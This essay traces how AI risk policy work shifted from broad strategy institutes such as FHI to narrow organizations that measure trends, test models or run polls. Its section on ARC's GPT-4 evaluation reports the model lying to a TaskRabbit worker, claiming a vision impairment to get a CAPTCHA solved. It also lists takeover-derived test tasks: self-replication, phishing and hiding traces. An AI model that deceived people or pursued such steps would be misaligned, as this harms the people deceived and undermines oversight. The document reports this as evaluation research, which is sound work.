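# Why AI risk policy work moved from generalist strategy groups to single-service organizations

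## What generalist strategy groups and single-service organizations did

AI risk policy is the work of deciding what governments and companies should do about the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Clarke (2022), in *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, guessed that only around 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects. The leading groups at that time tended to study the whole problem, from the ethics of the far future to relations between the United States and China. In 2022 and 2023, the same community put new effort into much narrower organizations that tested AI models, collected data on AI progress or polled the public. Meanwhile, the broad groups shrank, closed or changed.

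A generalist strategy group is a research group that can study any question relevant to how advanced AI could go well or badly. A single-service organization supplies one kind of output, such as model tests, trend data or polls. Both labels were applied in hindsight, since the founders used other terms, such as "research initiative" and "think tank". Some of their organizations fit the label only loosely.

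### The generalists

The best-known generalist group was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and hired philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, reports that it had around 40 staff at its peak, just before the COVID-19 pandemic (Sandberg, 2024). They worked on human enhancement, engineered pandemics, emulating brains in software, the moral standing of digital minds and why nobody has found extraterrestrial life.

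Macrostrategy, the study of how present choices affect humanity's long-run prospects, connected this work. Bostrom wrote in 2006 that FHI pursued "an opportunistic research agenda", meaning that its staff chose questions that seemed open to analysis and whose answers seemed likely to matter. This led to a habit that Sandberg describes, in which FHI researchers took up a neglected topic, showed that progress was possible, and handed it to others once it had matured. They wrote papers, books and reports, and shared the results with academics, other researchers, officials and entrepreneurs.

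AI became a main topic at FHI around 2011, while Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2017 Allan Dafoe joined FHI to set up its Governance of AI Program. The reasoning was that a technical method for building safe AI would not be enough if nobody could get companies and states to use it. The program's questions were as broad as FHI's. In a talk at an effective altruism conference that year, Dafoe called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy", which would cover humanity's highest interests, the likely international dynamics and the most promising routes to a good future. The program's researchers later wrote about China's AI capabilities, the failed 1946 plan for international control of nuclear weapons, and a "windfall clause" under which AI companies would share extreme profits. The program grew into FHI's largest team, and in 2021 it left Oxford to become an independent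 organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

AI Impacts, a smaller group that Katja Grace helped to found, did more empirical work. Its researchers investigated questions such as whether AI progress would come gradually or in a sudden jump. Grace led a 2017 survey in which AI experts said they expected human-level AI within a few decades and put the probability of extinction, or something about as bad, well above zero. Follow-up surveys came in 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts has also published a digest of American opinion polls on AI. Unlike single-service organizations, this generalist group chose its methods to suit the question, so its researchers could use a survey or a dataset for one project and write a conceptual essay for the next.

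### From strategy research to policy

Clarke described a spectrum from foundational research to practical policy to explain how this work would change what a government does.

| Kind of work | What it produces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy research | High-level goals that would improve the outcome of advanced AI | Finding out whether AI progress will be sudden; if so, governance should concentrate on the few actors in front |
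| Tactics research | Plans for reaching those goals | Practices that let outsiders verify what AI developers claim about their own work |
| Policy development | A precise request, in language a policymaker can use | A commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command and control |
| Policy advocacy | The right person making the request to the right official at the right time | A British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, pressing for that commitment |
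| Policy implementation | The policy in force | Civil servants or company staff carrying it out |

Clarke listed some of the people at FHI, GovAI and similar institutes under the two research stages, along with some at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI. Ideas could move in both directions along the spectrum, since a researcher who knows what is politically feasible will choose different questions. The spectrum mostly described what people hoped would happen, and a commenter under the post doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet gone all the way from strategy to implementation.

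Both generalist groups and single-service organizations can do strategy research. Clarke warned readers not to confuse strategy research with research on broad questions. Estimating how much computation the human brain uses, for example, is strategy research if the estimate helps predict when transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) will arrive and that date affects which goals are worth pursuing. Clarke called this kind "targeted". "Exploratory" strategy research starts without a clear idea of which further question it will help to answer, as when somebody studies China's industrial policy because it will probably turn out to matter. A single-service organization can do a great deal of targeted strategy research but has much less room for exploratory work.

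### The single-service organizations

Epoch, now Epoch AI, began in April 2022 and provides data on trends in machine learning and forecasts based on them. In its launch announcement, Epoch said its mission was to clarify when and how transformative AI will arrive. It said it wanted to inform grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers. Jaime Sevilla led the founding team of seven. Two of the other founders had ties to the generalist groups, Lennart Heim through GovAI and Tamay Besiroglu through an earlier job at FHI.

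The work that established Epoch's reputation slightly predates the organization. In February 2022, in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone AI systems, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train each one. They released the dataset for free with an interactive chart, and The Economist and the OECD soon used the work. Epoch's founders also published plain guides to two forecasting models built by other people, for readers who had heard of the models but could not follow them.

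ARC Evals supplied model evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. It started in 2022 as a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on making AI systems do what people intend. Most people first learned of its work in March 2023, from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The report describes a preliminary evaluation in which ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concludes that the model was "probably not yet capable" of doing so.

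Beth Barnes, who led the team, announced its first public report on the forum LessWrong on 1 August 2023. For that report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four simple agents by connecting language models to tools for running code and browsing the web. They tested each agent on 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a file system, and one of the hardest was to steal a student's login with a phishing email (the student had agreed, and the testers intercepted the messages). A person marked each attempt as complete, partially complete or not complete. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The team added that this did not rule out more dangerous agents in the near future, because better tools or further training could make the same models more capable.

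According to *Updates*, METR's dated list of publications, the team announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and it took the name METR, for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, on 4 December 2023. METR both studies AI companies and works with them. It says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and that they give it access to their models and tokens, the units in which developers meter a model's use. It also works with public bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. METR still tests models as its basic product, and in September 2026 it published a summary of its pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It now also reviews companies' own risk reports and tries to break their internal monitoring systems.

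The third case, the AI Policy Institute, uses polling as its main selling point. Daniel Colson founded it (one biographical note says "co-founded"), and it opened in August 2023 with a survey of 1,001 American voters that YouGov conducted from 18 to 21 July. The institute's release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023), gives as its main findings that 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. The release inconsistently reports the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, giving 83 percent in one place and 86 percent in another.

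The AI Policy Institute intended its work for policymakers and journalists. It promised them frequent surveys, reactions to bills then before Congress, and its own policy proposals. It also said it would advocate guardrails on AI and use public opinion to "pressure lawmakers to take action". Of the three organizations, it fits the single-service model least well, because it uses its one distinctive output to advance a cause, and Colson now also runs a separate lobbying organization, the AI Policy Network.

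### A strategy paper and a growth rate

Two products show the contrast. The first is *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which Bostrom published as an FHI technical report in 2016 and in the journal *Global Policy* in 2017. Bostrom asks whether it would be good for the world if AI developers shared their source code, science, safety methods and goals.

The argument concerns two problems: the control problem, which is how to build AI systems that do what their designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to get the people whom such systems empower to use them for the common good. Openness about code and science would let more developers work near the frontier, so the race to build advanced AI would become closer. If a safety mechanism needs six more months of work after the rest of the system is finished, a developer with a long lead can wait, but a developer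 who waits in a close race may lose to one who does not. This counts against openness, but a closer race also makes it less likely that a small group will capture the benefits of AI for itself.

Bostrom then shows that part of the answer depends on whose welfare counts. Openness may bring advanced AI sooner. Almost one percent of the people now alive die each year, so even a small gain in speed could matter a lot to somebody who gives them priority over future generations. Somebody who weighs all generations equally should care more about avoiding extinction. Bostrom favors openness about safety measures and goals, but treats openness about code and science as a complex tradeoff. He says at the outset that definitive answers to this type of question are typically impossible.

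Now the second product. Sevilla and colleagues found that from 2010 to 2022 the training compute of ordinary milestone systems grew by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the yearly growth factor is

10^0.6 ≈ 3.98,

or about fourfold. The doubling time gives a check. The estimate was 5.7 months, which means about 2.1 doublings a year, and 2^2.1 ≈ 4.3. (The small gap comes from rounding.) The uncertainty is wide: the range for the slope runs from 0.4 to 0.9, or from roughly 2.5-fold to eightfold growth. For the very largest systems since late 2015 the central estimate was slower, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, though it rested on only 16 systems.

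This number also depends on judgment. Sevilla and colleagues admit that they first decided by intuition which systems belonged to the large-scale group, then found a statistical rule to justify the choice. But a skeptic can download the data and draw the line elsewhere. Earlier researchers had put the doubling time at 3.4 months for one period and at more than two years for another, and Sevilla and colleagues could trace the disagreement to small samples that mixed two separate trends. A reader who disagrees with Bostrom has no comparable analysis to rerun and has to argue about how close the race will be, how much safety measures will slow a developer down, and what we owe to people not yet born. Still, a growth rate alone can't settle policy. Deciding whether fourfold growth is a reason to slow AI down, share it or leave it alone takes the kind of argument Bostrom makes.

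### Dates and explanations

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | FHI launches its Governance of AI Program; *Global Policy* publishes Bostrom's paper on openness |
| 2021 | The program leaves Oxford and becomes GovAI |
| February 2022 | Sevilla and colleagues publish their compute data |
| April 2022 | Epoch begins |
| 2022 | ARC Evals begins inside ARC |
| March 2023 | OpenAI reports ARC's evaluation of GPT-4 |
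| August 2023 | ARC Evals releases its first public report; the AI Policy Institute launches |
| December 2023 | ARC Evals becomes METR |
| 16 April 2024 | FHI closes |

Few of the people involved have written about why the effort moved, so most explanations are reconstructions. One is that strategy research had stalled just as AI models became good enough to be worth measuring. Another is that funders may have preferred work they could assess, and a third is that policymakers wanted numbers and test results they could use. Organizations that looked neutral may also have won trust that groups with a known worldview could not. The last explanation is that single-service organizations did not displace the generalist groups, which declined for other reasons or carried on in another form.

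## The view that strategy research had stalled and AI models had become measurable

In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Luke Muehlhauser described how little strategy research had settled. He led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had become FHI's most important funder. He reported spending hundreds of hours discussing intermediate goals with other "veterans" of the field. An intermediate goal is a nearer aim, such as a law or a norm, pursued because it should improve the final outcome. There were very few goals that the veterans agreed would do more good than harm. They also disagreed about more basic questions, such as whether faster or slower AI progress lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe, and whether anyone could reliably align a superhuman system built with known methods.

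Muehlhauser thought there might be even less agreement than a few years earlier, though he noted that the field now had more veterans and so more views. He and several others had done research to increase strategic clarity, which means understanding the problem well enough to know which intermediate goals are worth pursuing. He wrote that it was "not clear" they had much more of it than before.

This is one man's report of private conversations, and he published no tally of who held which view. But Open Philanthropy had funded some of this research and he had done some of it himself, so he had little reason to undersell it. He described the field as stuck, but thought major breakthroughs might come within a few years.

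### Clarity, consensus and coherence

Experts can disagree even when some of them understand the problem well. In 2022 Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, separated three things that the field might need:

- **Strategic clarity** is a well-grounded model of both the technology and the policy world, detailed enough to yield a plan.
- **Strategic consensus** means that almost everyone in the field shares the same plan.
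- **Strategic coherence** means that different people's plans do not wreck one another.

Suppose one group has a sound plan that starts with slowing AI down, while another is helping a careful company move faster. The first group has clarity, but the field lacks consensus, and it also lacks coherence if each group's success undoes the other's.

Muehlhauser's evidence was mostly that the veterans disagreed. He inferred the lack of clarity from this, arguing that they disagreed because the underlying questions were so hard to resolve empirically. Maas also found that, despite a rich body of work, most of the community had not come to share any one view. But he left open whether the field needed consensus, since several different strategies might serve it better than one, as long as they were coherent.

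If Maas was right about that, the field could make progress on shared facts without first settling its disputes. People who want to slow AI down and people who want to speed it up can both use a measurement of what a model can do. ARC Evals said on an early version of its home page that it would assess risks accurately "rather than advocate for 'faster' or 'slower' AI progress". It therefore took no side on the question that had split Muehlhauser's veterans. The veterans' failure may not have been the reason, since a team that depends on AI companies for access has other reasons to stay out of the argument.

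### Why the questions resist progress

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, contrasted two frames for deciding how fast to develop AI. In the "caution" frame, the main danger is that people lose control of AI systems, so extra time is valuable. In the "competition" frame, the main danger is that the wrong government or company gets powerful AI first, so a more responsible developer should hurry. An action that helps under one frame can do harm under the other.

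Some invented numbers show how much trouble this causes. Let *p* be the probability that the caution frame is right. Suppose that slowing AI down cuts the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points if the caution frame is right, and raises it by two points if the competition frame is right. The expected reduction in risk, in percentage points, is then

2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2.

A researcher who sets *p* at 0.6 expects slowing down to reduce the risk by 0.4 points, while one who sets *p* at 0.4 expects slowing down to increase it by the same amount. Their estimates differ only modestly, but they should recommend opposite policies. Not knowing whether reaching a goal would do good or harm is called sign uncertainty.

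Muehlhauser wrote that the value of an intermediate goal depends on many factors, and that researchers had studied only a few of them in depth. If that value depended on ten yes-or-no factors, there would be 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations. If research settled three factors, 128 combinations would remain, and the best policy might differ among them.

Many of the factors also lie far in the future, and Muehlhauser doubted whether anyone can forecast successfully at long range. He guessed that if there is a period before 2100 in which people make the most important decisions about AI, it will most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. A strategist who recommended a policy in 2021 could therefore wait decades to find out whether it was good, and even then would never see what would have happened without it.

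Muehlhauser added that strategic agreement had been harder to reach in AI governance than in pandemic prevention, which Open Philanthropy also funded out of concern for the long-term future. A long-term outlook therefore can't fully explain the difficulty. A plausible further reason, which he didn't propose, is that pandemic researchers can study past outbreaks and existing pathogens, whereas in 2021 nobody could study a transformative AI system.

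Some research had helped him, however, and he listed it in a footnote. The list included OpenAI's work on computing power and on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves as its developers use more computation and data. It also included Open Philanthropy's own reports on when transformative AI might arrive, and studies of the semiconductor supply chain by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. So a year before Epoch began, much of the clarity Muehlhauser felt he had gained came from quantitative or otherwise concrete work. The one clear exception was *The Age of Em*, a speculative book by the economist Robin Hanson about a society of emulated brains. The footnote is probably the best evidence in his post for a turn toward measurement, and it also counts against the idea that strategic questions had yielded nothing.

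### Enough models to plot and test

People wanted to measure AI progress before they had the means to. According to Sandberg, Bostrom argued in a 1997 paper that enough computing power for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. Such forecasts relied on the steady improvement of computer chips and a guess about how much computation the brain performs. By 2022, Sevilla and colleagues could plot the training compute of more than a hundred AI systems.

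Tests also need a model that can do part of the task. If every model fails completely, the tester learns little about which is closer to succeeding. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that in five years the leading systems went from basic text generation to carrying out machine learning research projects that last several hours. GPT-4 fell partway between the two. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, Barnes described explaining a complicated arrangement of servers and programs to the model and finding that it could take sensible actions within it. She was more impressed after she tried to explain the same arrangement to people and saw how confusing it was.

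Karnofsky later described the change in similar terms. Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, wrote that AI safety work used to consist mostly of theorizing or persuading and was "frustrating and low feedback", whereas there is now plenty of concrete work to do. This participant's account comes close to the stall explanation, but it is a recollection from years afterwards and concerns AI safety as a whole. Karnofsky was also working at Anthropic by then, where concrete work on models is easy to find.

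### Nearcasting

Strategists also found a way to reason from present-day AI. In 2022 Karnofsky proposed "AI strategy nearcasting", in which strategists assume that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. In one version, it arrives soon and developers build it with the methods they already use. Karnofsky took the name from nowcasting, in which election forecasters estimate who would win if people voted today.

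His example was an imaginary company called Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. They would train it on many kinds of task, with people approving or disapproving of what it did. They could also delay a system's release by 6 to 24 months to make it safer before a competitor released a similar but less safe one. With these facts fixed, Karnofsky could ask what Magma should do and which work today would help. He planned to ask afterwards how the answers would change if the future differed from the scenario.

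Nearcasting narrows the problem because a nearcaster doesn't have to consider AI designs that nobody has invented. The exercise can also be repeated every few years to see how the conclusions change. Karnofsky didn't consider this a good feedback loop, but he saw some appeal in it because the field had so few. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later. One commenter objected that the name gave the method credibility by association with nowcasting, whose practitioners have a record of success.

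A more serious worry is that nearcasting may make strategists neglect slower or stranger futures. Karnofsky anticipated this worry and argued that early preparation is most valuable if transformative AI comes soon, because people will have the least time to react. That is a reason to study the near case first, but it doesn't make that case more likely.

*Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) included nearcasting among ten approaches a strategist could use, along with modeling specific threats, working backwards from futures that go well, and listing what governments and AI companies can do. Stein-Perlman wrote it for AI Impacts in February 2023, so at least one generalist group was still doing strategy research after Epoch and ARC Evals had started. He still described not knowing what would be good for people to do as a bottleneck, and referred readers to Muehlhauser's post.

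If transformative AI will resemble today's systems, strategists have a reason to want today's systems tested, because the results would be evidence about transformative AI. Nearcasting and ARC Evals also had at least one person in common, since Karnofsky was an adviser to ARC Evals. This doesn't show that nearcasting produced the tests. The ARC Evals team had been working on them since at least the summer of 2022, and someone could want to test a powerful model without a theory of strategy.

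### ARC's test of GPT-4

ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, an ability called autonomous replication. Kinniment and colleagues later studied this together with a model's ability to adapt to new challenges, and argued that systems with these abilities could have far-reaching effects that are hard to anticipate.

The tasks came from strategic reasoning. Barnes said that the team imagined the easiest way an AI could take over, picked out the hardest steps, and built tasks from them. The tasks included installing an open-source language model on a new server, carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, hiding traces of activity on a server, and hiring people online for simple jobs.

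The procedure went roughly as follows:

1. The testers connected GPT-4 to a simple program that ran any code the model wrote and sent back the result, so that the model could choose its next action. The model could also reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself.
2. They gave it a description of the task and the tools. They had no good way to connect it to the web, so a person acted as its browser and carried out commands such as clicking on a link.
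3. Researchers stayed in the loop for anything that could be dangerous. ARC Evals later described simulating the result of a risky action, for instance by sending the model's email to a researcher, who replied in the target's place.
4. When the model got stuck, the testers changed the tools or the prompt and tried again.

ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4, or train it further on examples of the desired behavior. The testers tried to compensate for this. Sometimes they had the model suggest several actions and chose the most promising one, and sometimes they corrected an invented fact and let the model continue. If the model failed even with this help, the problem was probably more than a bad habit that fine-tuning could remove.

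The versions of GPT-4 that ARC tested failed at autonomous replication but completed parts of it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes the best-known episode, in which the model contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs. It wanted the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the solution.

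Other attempts failed. The model could list the steps of a phishing campaign, but it would send the email before building the fake website the email linked to. Barnes thought the model had a lot of knowledge but was poor at adapting it to the situation.

The people involved acknowledged that the test also had large gaps. In ARC's own account, which METR dates to 17 March 2023, Barnes called the testing so far "insufficient for many reasons". ARC never had the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. Weakness in those areas had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test and fine-tune the final version before anyone could make a reliable judgment.

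Even a better test could not have proved that a model lacked an ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists setting lower bounds on what a model can do as the first use of evaluations. A success proves that the model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right prompt or tools. ARC tried to get around this with manual corrections, but the problem remained in its later tests. According to *ARC Evals new report*, a summary of its fuller study from 2023, even training that an AI company did for unrelated purposes could make a model considerably better at the tasks.

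People had argued for years about whether an AI might seize resources and evade control, and the test let them watch a model try some of the steps. Barnes said the subject felt "a lot less speculative" to her after she had worked through the details. But the test did not settle whether AI progress should be faster or slower. Testing has also become harder as models have improved. Open Philanthropy later judged that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play" and called for much more demanding tests.

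### The case for a handover

A more favorable interpretation is that strategy researchers had succeeded well enough to hand parts of their work to others. This fits FHI's habit of passing on topics once they had matured, which Sandberg compared to raising seedlings in a greenhouse. Outside AI, FHI spent several years studying with the insurer Amlin whether the insurance industry's reliance on the same catastrophe models created a shared risk, then passed the research to another collaboration at Oxford. FHI also pioneered systematic surveys of AI experts about future progress, which are now common.

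Epoch AI fits this reading well. *Announcing Epoch* described an organization that "works to support AI strategy". It worked closely with Open Philanthropy and with the AI governance and strategy team at Rethink Priorities, a research organization that was also Epoch's fiscal sponsor, handling its money and legal status. Epoch's advisers included Tom Davidson, an Open Philanthropy researcher who was modeling how quickly AI would go from useful to transformative.

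Epoch also took its questions from models strategists had already built. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020 for a report on when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra used comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of the human brain, to estimate how much training compute a transformative system might need. She then estimated when someone could afford it. Her model was one of the two that Epoch's founders had explained in their guides, and Epoch planned to make its own quantitative forecasts on the same question.

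Davidson's model started from a similar estimate. In his main case, training an AI that could do all human jobs would take about 10^36 operations with the algorithms of the time. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports his central forecast of about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson credited Epoch with building the interactive version of the model, which lets readers change the assumptions and see how the results change.

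A rough calculation shows why a strategist with such a model would want Epoch's data. The largest training runs of early 2022 used around 10^24 operations, which is 12 orders of magnitude short of 10^36. If training compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, as Sevilla and colleagues found for ordinary milestone systems, closing the gap takes

12 / 0.6 = 20 years.

At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, their estimate for the largest systems, it takes 30 years. Davidson's model is much richer than this and allows for better algorithms, which shorten the wait. But a difference of a decade can depend on one measured growth rate, which strategists could not work out by reasoning alone.

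ARC Evals drew less directly on the generalist strategy groups. It grew out of a group that worked on technical alignment, Barnes had previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and no strategy group gave it a project. But its concern about power-seeking came from strategy research. OpenAI justified testing for power-seeking partly with the argument that power and resources are useful for almost any goal, which FHI researchers had helped to formalize under the name "instrumental convergence".

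Sandberg's history also gives reasons for doubt. He wrote it as an epitaph for an institute where he had spent much of his career, and "handed on" is a kinder description than "given up". He conceded that many of the organizations FHI had seeded were unlike it or had different goals. FHI also moved on from one of its first subjects, the ethics of human enhancement, without resolving it. It did so partly because the debate had settled into several fixed positions by the end of the 2000s, and partly because AI and extinction risks seemed more urgent.

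### Telling exhaustion from a handover

Under either reading, strategists would do less of their old work while new groups measured AI models. The readings differ in what other evidence a historian should find.

| Evidence | If strategy research was exhausted | If strategists handed work over |
|---|---|---|
| How the new groups chose their questions | Founders chose questions because they could answer them | Strategists had already asked for the answers |
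| What strategists did with the results | Little, because they had moved to other work | They put the results into broader models and plans |
| The state of the broad question | Camps with fixed positions | A partial answer that others could build on |
| Why people changed jobs | Frustration at the lack of progress | The topic no longer needed a generalist |

The first two rows make Epoch look like a handover. In 2021, Muehlhauser had advised newcomers to consider answering narrow questions that more experienced people had identified as useful for decisions, even if the newcomers didn't know all the reasons. Epoch's founders weren't really newcomers, but they worked on questions of that type, and Davidson used their help.

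The third row, on whether faster or slower AI progress is safer, supports the opposite conclusion. Nobody handed over that question because nobody had even a partial answer. ARC Evals declined to take a side. The AI Policy Institute asked voters which they preferred, but their preferences don't show which would lower the risk. So strategists most likely handed over the questions that had become measurable but stayed stuck on what to do with the answers.

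The AI Policy Institute's polling is also hard to explain on either reading. Pollsters could have asked Americans about AI as easily in 2012 as in 2023, so better models didn't make public opinion measurable, though they may have made it more interesting. There is also little evidence that strategists had been waiting for poll results. Some other cause must explain why polling grew at the same time as model testing.

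Evidence for the last row is thin, since few people have publicly explained why they changed jobs. Grant applications and letters from 2021 and 2022 would help, because founders had to tell funders why their questions mattered. Someone could also ask the same veterans Muehlhauser's questions again. If their answers have moved closer together since 2021 because of compute trends or model tests, by their own account, the new organizations supplied something that strategy research had been missing. If they still disagree as much as before despite having far better data, a shortage of data did not cause their disagreement.

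## The view that funders preferred work they could assess

Much of the money for new AI risk policy organizations came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation mostly distributes the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their philanthropy, Good Ventures. If its staff found datasets easier to judge than essays on grand strategy, they could have shifted the field toward measurement just by choosing which proposals to fund.

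In 2023, Open Philanthropy had about 110 staff and gave away more than $750 million a year across all its causes. Its weight is easiest to see in a single grantee. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the donations of $70,000 or more that Epoch has received. Coefficient Giving's grants add up to about $47.8 million, and all the other donations with a stated amount add up to about $2.2 million, so one donor supplied roughly 96 percent of the total. (Epoch also earns money from clients such as Google DeepMind and the British government, so the donor's share of its whole income is lower.)

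Even a small change in what a funder this large supports can greatly affect grantees. According to *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz and Tuna decided to stop funding a handful of sub-causes that made up less than 5 percent of their annual grantmaking. Open Philanthropy apologized to the affected grantees for the surprise. A founder who expects to depend on one donor also has a reason to guess what that donor will like before writing a proposal. If the founder expects a rejection and never starts the organization, it won't appear in grant records.

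### How possible harm lowers the value of a grant

In 2020 Muehlhauser explained how his team chose its grants in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. A footnote works through the effect of sign uncertainty, measuring results in arbitrary units of social benefit. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units. Its expected value is

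(0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose that the chance of achieving nothing is only 40 percent, and that there is a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected value becomes

(0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units,

or one unit for every $50,000. The second grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but each unit of benefit now costs twice as much.

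Open Philanthropy practices what it calls hits-based giving, accepting many failures for the sake of a few large successes. Muehlhauser argued that a funder taking this approach can tolerate a high chance of achieving nothing much more easily than a high chance of doing harm. He had met sign uncertainty, or doubt about whether work would do good or harm, more often in AI governance than in some of the foundation's other areas, such as technical alignment work, and it was often enough to rule a goal out.

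The footnote doesn't cover measurement, but it is easy to extend to include it. The first two rows of the table below are Muehlhauser's, and the third is invented for illustration.

| A $1 million grant | Possible benefit | Possible harm | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold project that can only fail or succeed | 40% chance of +100 | None | 40 units |
| Bold project that could backfire | 40% chance of +100 | 20% chance of −100 | 20 units |
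| Modest measurement project | 70% chance of +40 | 5% chance of −20 | 27 units |

If the funder wants at least 25 units for its million dollars, it will pay for the measurement project and turn down the bold one, which could backfire, even though the bold project's best result is two and a half times as good. The choice depends heavily on the estimated chance of harm, *q*. The bold project is worth 40 − 100*q* units, so it is worth more than the measurement project whenever *q* is below 0.13.

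Information can also make the risky grant more cost-effective. Suppose a $1 million study would reveal in advance which of the three outcomes the grant would have. The funder could then make the grant only in the 40 percent of cases where it does good. Including the study, it would spend $1.4 million on average for an expected 40 units, or $35,000 a unit instead of $50,000. No real study is that reliable, but a less reliable one could still be worth its cost.

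But this reasoning applies to strategy research as much as to measurement. A strategy paper that correctly showed the bold project to be harmful would be just as valuable. Open Philanthropy funded such work in 2020, including research at GovAI on which intermediate goals would help. Uncertainty about whether a project would help or harm is therefore a reason to prefer research to advocacy, but it doesn't explain why a funder would prefer Epoch to FHI.

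Muehlhauser's own example of successful grantmaking also had little to do with measurement. He opened the post with the collapse of the Soviet Union, when the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded policy analysis by a task force on the danger of loose nuclear weapons. Its members briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who then wrote the law under which the United States helped former Soviet states dismantle more than 7,600 warheads.

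### Work that outsiders could do

By 2021 Open Philanthropy's difficulty was finding projects to fund. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser wrote that the foundation had struggled since about 2015 to give money to AI governance as fast as it wanted. He blamed three bottlenecks:

1. Very few people were sympathetic to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, and even fewer of them had the skills and interest to work on AI governance. He guessed that a few thousand people in the world would call themselves primarily longtermist.
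2. The foundation lacked the strategic clarity to know which intermediate goals were worth the money.
3. Research that could supply this clarity was hard to define and scope for people who did not themselves think from a longtermist perspective.

The bottlenecks made one another worse. With a clear list of good goals, the foundation could have paid anyone competent to pursue them. But it needed research to draw up that list. The few available longtermists could not do all of the research, and it was hard to write instructions for anyone else to do it.

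Muehlhauser explained the last difficulty by saying that people approach the same question differently depending on the outcomes they have in mind. In considering whether AI developers should publish their code, an economist who cares about consumer prices would study competition among companies, while a longtermist would ask about the race to build advanced AI, as Bostrom did. The economist's paper could be excellent but of no use to the funder. In a minority of cases, the research itself also risked spreading dangerous information.

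A measurement project leaves less room for this kind of mismatch. A longtermist and a statistician who has never thought about human extinction would understand the task "Estimate how many operations it took to train these systems" in much the same way. The statistician can do the work, and another statistician can check it. Such work is a legible output, meaning that an outsider can judge its quality without sharing its maker's worldview. It also widens the pool of possible staff, which eases the shortage of longtermists. Somebody with a view about strategy still has to decide what is worth measuring, as ARC did when it derived its tests from imagined AI takeovers.

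Muehlhauser did not apply this point to measurement in the post, so that application is an inference. The early organizations support it only weakly. Epoch and ARC Evals could have hired people indifferent to the far future, but their founders shared many of the funder's concerns. Open Philanthropy had also never limited its funding to longtermists. By Muehlhauser's account, the vast majority of its AI governance grants had gone to people who, as far as he knew, were not sympathetic to longtermism and may not have heard of it.

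### Legible output and harmless output

A funder who prefers work they can assess and a funder who fears doing harm would both have supported Epoch's first dataset, so that grant can't show which motive led to it. The two funders would make different decisions about other kinds of projects.

| Project | A funder who wants legible output | A funder who wants to avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| Data on training compute | Likely to pay | Likely to pay |
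| Conceptual research on which goals would help | Hesitates, because quality is hard to judge | Likely to pay |
| A campaign for a particular law | Likely to pay, because success is easy to see | Hesitates, because the law may backfire |
| A test that AI companies can use to improve their models | Likely to pay | Hesitates |

The last row describes a real concern about measurement. Epoch AI acknowledges that many of its projects may help to advance AI, and its staff disagree about whether that will be good for the world. It built FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, with OpenAI. Open Philanthropy kept funding Epoch and in March 2025 added $70,000 to improve FrontierMath. The foundation may have judged that better public information outweighed the harm, so the grants don't refute the harm-avoidance motive, but measurement was not automatically the safe choice.

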